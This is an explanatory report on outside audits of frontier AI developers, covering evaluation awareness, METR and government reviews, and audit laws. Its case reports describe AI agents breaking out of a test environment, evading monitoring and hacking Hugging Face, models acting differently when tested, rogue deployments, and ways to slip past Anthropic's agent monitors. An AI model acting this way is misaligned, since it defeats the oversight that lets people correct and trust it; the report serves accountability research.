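Apollo Research found signs in GPT-5.5's written reasoning that the model often suspected it was being tested, but a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for signs of such unstated recognition in Claude models, using its tool for translating their internal activity. It found them in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during programming, although the model never mentioned a test. The signs also appeared in 26 per cent of transcripts from a popular programming benchmark, but in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. These figures are rough estimates because the tool sometimes invents details.

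*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic document in which a third-party evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment. The evaluator considered its own results unreliable because the model had so often remarked on being tested.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers adjusted the internal activity of a model trained to act differently in tests, so that it behaved as it did with real users. Auditors need access to a model's internals to use this method.

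Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that a saboteur able to recognise the audit might have passed it. The detection rates from planted-flaw experiments are probably too high for models that change their behaviour in tests.

### What "no problem found" is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a clean audit should change a reader's mind. Let p be the chance that a model has a hidden flaw before the audit, d the chance that the audit detects a flaw if there is one, and f the chance that it accuses a sound model. Then:

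P(flaw, given that the audit found nothing) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose that p is 10 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration. AuditBench gives a detection rate of 35.5 per cent for an agent with ordinary chat. Assume for now that it never accuses a sound model:

0.10 × 0.645 / (0.10 × 0.645 + 0.90) = 0.067

The clean audit lowers the chance of a hidden flaw from 10 per cent to 6.7 per cent. With the best tool, which detected 58.0 per cent of flaws, the chance falls to 4.5 per cent. To lower it to 1 per cent, an audit would have to detect about 91 per cent of flaws. The best tool came close to that only on the easiest group of models, where it found 86.6 per cent.

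These results overstate how well an auditor would do in practice, because AuditBench's agent could make ten guesses, whereas a real auditor has to decide whether any suspicion is strong enough to report. False alarms also make a clean result less reassuring, because fewer sound models receive one. If the agent with ordinary chat wrongly flagged a fifth of sound models, the chance of a flaw after a clean result would be 8.2 per cent instead of 6.7 per cent.

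The reader's initial estimate matters even more, and nobody has measured how common hidden flaws are in frontier models. A reader who started with a 50 per cent chance that the model had a hidden flaw should still put it at 39 per cent after the same clean audit, assuming no false alarms.

Repeating an audit helps only if the second attempt can find what the first one missed. If three ordinary-chat audits were independent, three clean results would lower the chance that the model has a flaw from 10 per cent to 2.9 per cent. But if the method always finds some flaws and never finds others, the first clean result lowers the chance to 6.7 per cent and further ones don't change it. The AuditBench results lie between these cases, since ordinary chat found one flaw in 60 of 64 runs and another in one of 16. A second auditor with different tools would therefore usually add more than a repeat of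 the first audit.

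## Case reports of outside reviews at AI companies

Reports of real reviews can show what a company let outsiders see, what the outsiders found, and what the company did about it, but not how many problems the reviewers missed, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a model on sale. Researchers who plant a flaw in a model, by contrast, know what reviewers should find.

Most of the detailed reports come from METR, the nonprofit that now has a team inside Anthropic. METR runs on donations, although companies it has assessed give it access and free use of their models. Its income doesn't depend on pleasing a client, as a Gujarat auditor's did, but its next invitation might. The terms of its reviews have varied a good deal:

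| Subject of the review | Time | Main access | Company's control over the published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models, 2025 | About ten weeks | Unredacted report, written answers, talks with staff | Could check for confidential material, but changed nothing |
| Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, March 2026 | One person for three weeks | Live internal systems | Had no right of approval, though METR left out some context |
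| OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face hack, July–August 2026 | Six days on site | Transcripts and staff, but not the model | Could redact almost anything that was not public |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, 2026 | Ten working days | The model and its reasoning, Anthropic's test scores, one interview | Could edit the text, which METR then approved |
| The pace of Anthropic's research, August–October 2026 | About 2.5 people for 11 weeks | Internal data, about 15 interviews | Could redact anything that was not public, but METR could disclose that it had |

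### Anthropic's report on sabotage

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low, though not negligible, risk of sabotage. By sabotage they meant harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Their reasons were that Opus 4 makes too many mistakes on long tasks, can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist between conversations. They wrote the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later take on under its own safety policy.

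METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR checked Anthropic's claims. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions that the risk report's argument depended on, and asked whether each was true. One assumption was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in a test. METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. Then it arranged to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but it had completed only one of these interviews when it published the review. Anthropic's answers remain confidential.

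In one of those answers, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down suspicious thoughts may learn to leave them out, and then people who read its reasoning will miss them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic's staff had apparently made an honest mistake, and they found it only because an outsider asked a follow-up question.

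METR agreed with the overall conclusion. An earlier version of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version lists three and nine, largely because Anthropic revised its report in between. METR still thought that Opus 4 might conceal bad motives, or recognise a test, without reasoning about it in writing. It also gave little weight to Anthropic's experiments with hidden objectives. The planted behaviours were common and easy to trigger, so finding them was weak evidence that Anthropic would catch rarer or subtler ones.

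The review began about three months after Opus 4 went on sale, so it could improve Anthropic's argument but not affect the release. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power that went into the model, and a company that lied consistently would probably have passed the review.

METR has continued to review Anthropic's risk reports. For the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions. It agreed with the report's conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak. Two months later it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, then issued an updated review covering the changes it expected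 Anthropic to make.

### The review of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. A company can't recall weights once people have copied them, so OpenAI wanted to know before the release how dangerous a determined user could make the models. Its staff retrained the larger model to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking. They concluded that even these versions stayed below what OpenAI's safety policy calls "high" capability.

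OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers received a draft paper, unpublished details of the training data and test set-up, and an hour to question the researchers. That made the exercise closer to peer review than to an audit. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked as most urgent. It added training data on fixing failed laboratory procedures, ran a new test that the model could not have been trained on, and replaced an outdated virology test.

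These counts come from OpenAI. METR posted its own summary on 23 October, 11 weeks after the release. But half of the recommendations led to changes while OpenAI could still have kept the weights private, which was not true of the sabotage review.

### Rivals testing each other

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Both switched off some of the outer safeguards for these tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with requests about drugs or weapons. In a test of how often models make up facts, OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of questions, so they gave few false answers but were often unhelpful.

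A rival has expertise that most outside reviewers lack and brings tests that the developer did not design, but it has the same mixed motives as a referee who works for a competitor. Neither company saw the other's training data, internal monitoring or unreleased models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the results came out in late August.

The arrangement also depended on relations between competitors. In early August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow safety tests.

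### Testing by government institutes

The American and British AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024. The institutes worked under voluntary agreements, with taxpayer funding, and published the results themselves. The American testers got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic released the model about four weeks before the institutes published their report, so its first customers could not have used the findings when deciding whether to adopt it.

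Later tests were more thorough and led companies to fix weaknesses. In 2025 the American institute, by then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining them with a trick that hijacks the AI itself, the testers could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, based partly on tests of model versions that had no safeguards. Both institutes also attacked Anthropic's filters, and one technique worked so widely that Anthropic redesigned the filters instead of patching them.

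The companies published these 2025 case reports themselves and had a strong incentive to choose ones that ended well. A company may also choose what gets tested. For example, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests for the British tests of GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks.

### Testing against a release date

METR's pre-release tests are much less extensive than its reviews of risk reports. In June 2026 it tried to quickly find an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities by giving the model 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, so METR (2026) could not establish an upper limit and said it would need more hard tasks to find one. It judged the model to be roughly in line with the existing trend, relying partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

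METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It used its own tests as supporting evidence. The summary appeared in Anthropic's system card, where readers could easily mistake it for a fully independent evaluation. METR helped to prevent this by stating the terms at the top.

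Developers can make short tests more useful. OpenAI sends evaluators advice on getting the best performance from its models, and since GPT-5 it has let METR and Apollo Research read the models' reasoning when they need it to judge whether a model is deceiving them. This help saves evaluators time, but they have to trust that the developer's advice is complete.

### The Frontier Risk Report

A review at release misses the models a company uses only internally. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, instead covered four companies over a fixed period, February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered a detailed questionnaire about how they used and monitored these models.

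METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible in the following months.

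Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks working inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving AI. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get access like that of an employee, usually in the company's offices. The researcher found several weaknesses in the software that watches Anthropic's agents:

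- The software monitored only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could change a single setting to relabel its activity and avoid monitoring.
- Because of a bug, nobody was monitoring subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work. Anthropic fixed this less than 24 hours after METR identified it.
- Simple tricks reliably fooled the AI models that read the agents' activity and decide whether to raise an alarm.

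METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider with access only to the model could not have found it, because the fault was in the software around the model. This is the best evidence so far that reviewers with employee-like access can find things that other reviewers can't. Anthropic gave this access without any reported leak or disruption.

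The weaknesses may be less alarming than they sound. METR noted that the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models do their hardest thinking in writing, so METR judged that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for them. But the review covered only some of Anthropic's monitoring systems, and METR's account doesn't mention any test of whether staff act on the alarms. Finding several flaws in three weeks also doesn't show how many remained.

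### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment, evaded monitoring and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the models' behavior. The groups planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits when early drafts of their report raised questions.

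Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity and 1.2 million message-board entries, far more than they could read. They handed much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They still identified one of the models' main motives, which was to find out how the program that marked the models' work was built.

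The investigators therefore depended on OpenAI for the transcripts, for permission to return and for most of what they could publish. There is no sign that METR or Redwood softened their findings, but readers can't check this.

### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic

The longest review so far concerned a claim that readers outside Anthropic could not test. In August 2026 Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a speedup above 2x plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x.

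In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The public statement made this result sound more comfortable than it was, though it was not false. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out the difference in wording.

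Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's own estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is large, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's main index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

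Readers can't examine most of the reasons for these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

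A year earlier, Anthropic had made only small redactions to its sabotage report, and METR had found them reasonable. The difference is probably that a rival could learn a great deal from how Anthropic speeds up its research, but little from why a model is unlikely to sabotage its maker. If so, outside reviewers will be least able to show their evidence on the questions where companies compete hardest.

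### What the companies gain and what it costs them

Companies can benefit from letting reviewers in. Reviewers found holes in Anthropic's monitoring before any model, as far as anyone knows, had used them to do serious harm. OpenAI found its own gaps through the Hugging Face hack, which it said "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Evaluators who already know a company's systems can investigate an incident sooner. Working on site may also be safer than access over the internet, which a thief could gain by stealing an evaluator's password.

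Outside reviews take up staff time, because someone has to vet the evaluators, supervise them, answer their questions and remove personal data from documents. Evaluators who work in the office may overhear plans that have nothing to do with the review. Their notes can also become evidence in a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues cite the American bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as reviews are voluntary, a company that invites scrutiny takes on risks that its competitors can avoid by refusing.

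Reviews also take up evaluators' time. Few organisations can do this work, and a team that spends three months at one company can't test another company's new model during those months. METR put roughly nine times as many working weeks into the research-speed assessment as into the March pilot.

### Contract terms

A contract between a company and its reviewers usually determines what the public will learn. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the right to publish without the developer's approval, as METR did with the Frontier Risk Report. The developer would have a limited time to correct errors and could redact information sensitive for security, legal or commercial reasons, but could not remove a finding because it was embarrassing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed similar limits.

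These limits may be weaker than they look, because "commercially sensitive" is a broad category that would probably cover Anthropic's redactions in the research-speed assessment. The evaluator's right to say whether the missing material affects the conclusions is therefore at least as important as the limits. METR had that right, and without it readers might have assumed they were seeing most of the evidence.

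Some contracts could also include an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings, so the public learns only the purpose and dates of the review. Charnock and colleagues accept that this might persuade more companies to take part. The clause would also distort the public record. Suppose companies commission 20 reviews, eight go badly, and the companies suppress four of those eight. The public would then see four bad reports out of 16, or 25 per cent, when the true share was 40 per cent. If every contract required the company to disclose that a review had taken place, readers could at least count the missing reports.

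Publishing the faults found in a review doesn't ensure that the company fixes them. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a named senior employee be responsible for responding to the findings and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board. They would like the most serious cases to go to a government body eventually, though they expect companies to resist this while reviews are voluntary. METR's public account of the March pilot describes no such procedure. Anthropic fixed the subagent bug quickly, but if it hadn't, METR would have had no formal way to press the matter.

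Someone also has to test the fixes. A company can fix one weakness and miss a similar one, and its monitoring software changes so often that a fix can stop working. An evaluator who has left may not find out until the next visit. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to stay permanently, test fixes as the company makes them and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The evaluators' outside colleagues would review their findings from time to time to keep them from growing too close to the company.

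Every company in these cases agreed to its review in advance, and most could choose what was reviewed and when. A developer with something to hide could refuse, or invite reviewers only when it expected a good result. If it knew the date, it could tidy its records first. To counter this, inspectors of food factories, drug makers and nuclear sites sometimes arrive unannounced, but no outside reviewer has yet done so at a frontier AI company.

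## What laws and company pledges require, and how one audit law has worked

AI developers can usually refuse an outside review. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to limit that choice, but most of their rules still let developers check themselves. Illinois is the only American state with a law requiring the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028.

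| Law or pledge | Who it covers | Outside check | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for listed uses and in some regulated products | None for most listed uses; an approved body for some biometric systems and for products | December 2027 (listed uses), August 2028 (products) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
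| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Their developers | External evaluators under a voluntary code, with exceptions | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | None | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | None | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
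| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Large frontier developers | Independent audit every year | January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | External auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | None |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts many of its duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or helps decide who gets welfare benefits. Before selling such a system, a provider must show that it meets requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. For loans, benefits and most other listed uses, the Act lets providers do this "conformity assessment" themselves, although Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, describes it as external.

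Makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an outside body to assess them unless they have fully applied official technical standards. AI used as a safety component of a medical device or similar product is assessed as part of the outside review the product already needs. The assessors can examine the training and test data. If other checks are not enough, they can also demand access to the model and its parameters, which is close to white-box access.

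The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't require outside testers. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal because few people do this work. The EU's AI Office can also test models itself or appoint experts to do so.

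### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws are similar. Their main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must each publish a framework explaining how they will identify and reduce catastrophic risks. In California and Illinois, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

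In California, a large developer must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Developers can also redact trade secrets and security information from what they publish if they describe and justify the redactions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says the idea behind the law is that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. The report also says that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI, so the verification part of the plan is less developed than the rest.

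New York's law doesn't require an audit either. A bill in the New York State Senate would add outside verifiers and give them unredacted documents and any other material they reasonably need. Developers could not make a verifier's pay depend on its findings, but until 2029 they could choose their own verifier, subject to some conditions.

The governor of Illinois signed the state's AI safety law on 6 July 2026. Under its yearly audit, described by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the auditor must be independent, have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and follow "generally accepted auditing standards". The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any failures and recommends improvements. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the attorney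 general and the state's emergency agency. The auditor also gets access to unredacted materials, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

Lawyers disagree about how much the audit covers. Levi and colleagues think it covers all the developer's obligations under the Act, and Cooley takes the same view in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) thinks it covers only the section on safety frameworks, which could leave incident reporting unaudited.

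On either reading, the auditor will judge a developer largely against its own framework. The law lists the topics the framework must address but lets the developer set the thresholds for dangerous abilities. A company with lax thresholds could therefore pass, while one that promised more and fell slightly short would have to publish its failure. Brundage and colleagues recommended outside standards to avoid this problem.

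The fines are small for companies of this size. A first violation in Illinois carries a fine of at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest developer covered. The EU's rules allow a fine of up to $300 million for a developer with revenue of $10 billion.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

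- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

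The accord creates no legal duty or penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The text leaves open turning the steps into law later.

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Each will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and will have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker commitment on board review, saying only that they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

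An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against, and each company will write its own standards. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments covers the auditor's access or the publication of its report. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a lenient firm for a narrow review.

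### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law requiring audits of frontier AI. The most detailed proposal for one is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes two levels of outside checking in the bill as introduced.

Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of their compliance with the Act. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would assess the developer continuously and could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. Fines could reach $1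 million per violation per day.

The IVO would have a much harder job than the auditor in Illinois, because it would have to decide whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. No test can settle that question, because it depends partly on how much risk the public should accept, a judgement Congress would be handing to a private firm.

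OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. A legal requirement could help a company that already invites reviewers, because its rivals could no longer avoid the cost of review by refusing it.

The sponsor has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, reports that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have barred states from adding their own audit rules, but the new one would not override stronger state laws. Transformer also describes two other major proposals, the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before an advanced model's release, and the draft SAFE AI Act, which would place government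 evaluators inside companies.

### Licensing the verifiers

Some states are deciding who may verify AI systems before they require anyone to hire a verifier. California passed two such laws in September. One officially designates independent verification organizations (IVOs) that can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but it doesn't require developers to use them. The other sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from offering audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has ordered a study of whether licensing would work.

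Connecticut will try out up to five IVOs in a voluntary pilot. Kalkar and colleagues note that a company that passes can use the result as evidence in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to take part, but also to look for a lenient verifier. As a useful safeguard, an Ohio bill would let the state withdraw a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete.

Kalkar and colleagues want clearer rules on access. Before the assessment, the verifier would write down what it needed to see and why. An oversight body would check that the request was proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. If the company still withheld something important, the verifier could publish a finding of "insufficient evidence". Withholding evidence would count against the company, much as it would under Vishwarupe and colleagues' rule for conference papers.

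They also object that most of these laws and bills focus on catastrophic risks from a few developers. Many more organisations buy AI and use it to make decisions about people, which can cause harm far below the threshold of 50 deaths. Since 2023, New York City has required audits of one such use, hiring.

### What New York City's bias audit calculates

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or sorts people applying for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer or the software vendor chooses and pays the auditor, who must not have helped build or run the tool. The employer must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

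The audit centres on one number, the impact ratio. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 men and 800 women, and selects 200 of the men and 120 of the women for interview:

selection rate for men = 200 / 1,000 = 0.20

selection rate for women = 120 / 800 = 0.15

impact ratio for women = 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75

The group with the highest selection rate always has a ratio of 1. The auditor makes the same calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The audit does not cover age or disability.

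A federal rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.80 as possible evidence of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The employer in this example could publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants might cite the figure in a lawsuit under other laws. A good ratio doesn't show that the tool works, since a lottery would also give ratios close to 1.

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the city's formula compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An auditor who follows it exactly can miss a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women take a test, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The women's ratio is 0.48 / 0.52, or 0.92, which looks fine. But if the employer interviews only the top 50, and they are 40 men and 10 women, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.02 / 0.08, or 0.25.

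### How many employers posted an audit

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, others may have posted an audit that the students didn't find, and many could have decided that the law didn't apply to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters look at a score alongside a CV can say that the score was just one factor. Nobody outside the company can check how much weight the recruiters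 gave the score, and the employer doesn't have to explain to anyone why it decided that the law didn't apply.

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it. The 18 published reports may also make hiring tools in general look better than they are, because an employer with a bad ratio has more reason to stop using the tool, decide that it isn't covered, or risk a fine for not publishing.

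### What the state comptroller found

The comptroller of New York State, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75 per cent went to the wrong place.

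Complaints were likely to be rare, because applicants who never received a notice would usually not know that software had screened them. Employers that ignored the law completely were therefore the least likely to draw a complaint.

The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These were not proven violations, but they make it hard to believe that exemptions explain all the missing audits.

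Weak enforcement was probably a bigger problem than the size of the fines. Fines start at $500 and rise to as much as $1,500, but each day of illegal use counts as a separate violation, so a year of violations could cost an employer almost $550,000 for one tool. The employer had little reason to worry about that if the city was unlikely to investigate. Before the trial, Gujarat's pollution auditors also faced strict rules that hardly anyone enforced.

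The two reviews show that a law that requires audits can produce very few published audits when employers decide whether they are covered and nobody checks the decision. Neither review measured whether this law made hiring fairer.

The frontier laws largely avoid that weakness, because revenue and computing power are much easier to establish than the weight a recruiter gave to a score, and only a handful of companies will meet both thresholds. But developers still make the initial decisions about whether an updated model is different enough to need a new report, what to redact, and how strict their own frameworks should be.

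### The case for compulsory audits

The main argument for a mandate is that companies can refuse voluntary reviews or set the terms. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits, told Kahn that AI companies "kind of write their own rules". A law would also apply to companies that have never invited a reviewer, which may be the ones that most need one.

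The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, compares AI auditors to the accountants who check large companies' books. It argues that fear of Arthur Andersen's fate keeps auditors honest, but the Enron case weakens that argument.

Brundage says that pressure for audits could also come from the market. Business customers might demand them before buying a model, insurers before covering one, and investors before putting in billions of dollars. These groups could act sooner than a legislature and change their demands more easily. But people who could be harmed by a model they never bought would have no say.

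### Immature standards and empty certificates

Many opponents focus on whether anyone is ready to do the audits. Two technology trade groups, CCIA and SIIA (2026), opposed a Massachusetts bill that would have required audits from January 2027. They argued that AI auditors have no recognised standards, licences or oversight, and that audits could become "process for process's sake". They wanted the state to study the question first, as Virginia is doing. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) similarly argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois requires auditors from a profession that doesn't yet exist.

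This objection is well founded. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but none exist for frontier AI. Supporters can reply that few firms will train auditors or develop standards until companies have to buy audits. Illinois left almost 18 months between signing its law and the first audit duty, whereas Massachusetts would have allowed six months from the date of the trade groups' letter. The first reports from Illinois may still differ too much in method to be compared.

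Even in a mature auditing profession, an auditor might confirm that a company has a framework, follows it and files its reports, although the framework misses an important danger, much as the 737 MAX passed certification despite a dangerous flaw. The risk is greatest if customers see only that a company passed. Illinois reduces this risk somewhat by requiring companies to publish a redacted report as well as a summary, but they may redact the parts readers need to judge the result.

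### Cost, security and legal risk

CCIA and SIIA also warn that audits would burden small businesses and start-ups. That is a weak objection to the Massachusetts bill, since only large frontier developers would have to be audited. The low estimate for a moderate-assurance (AAL-2) audit is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The time required of senior engineers may be a bigger burden than the fee. Costs could also matter more if legislators lowered the thresholds or if several states required different audits of the same model.

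Security is a more serious concern, because a compulsory auditor who can demand unredacted records gives thieves another target, and the company can no longer protect itself by refusing access. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body vet verifiers' staff and computer security, and that any verifier that mishandles secrets lose its designation. Lawmakers could also require auditors to work on the developer's premises, as METR's staff have at Anthropic.

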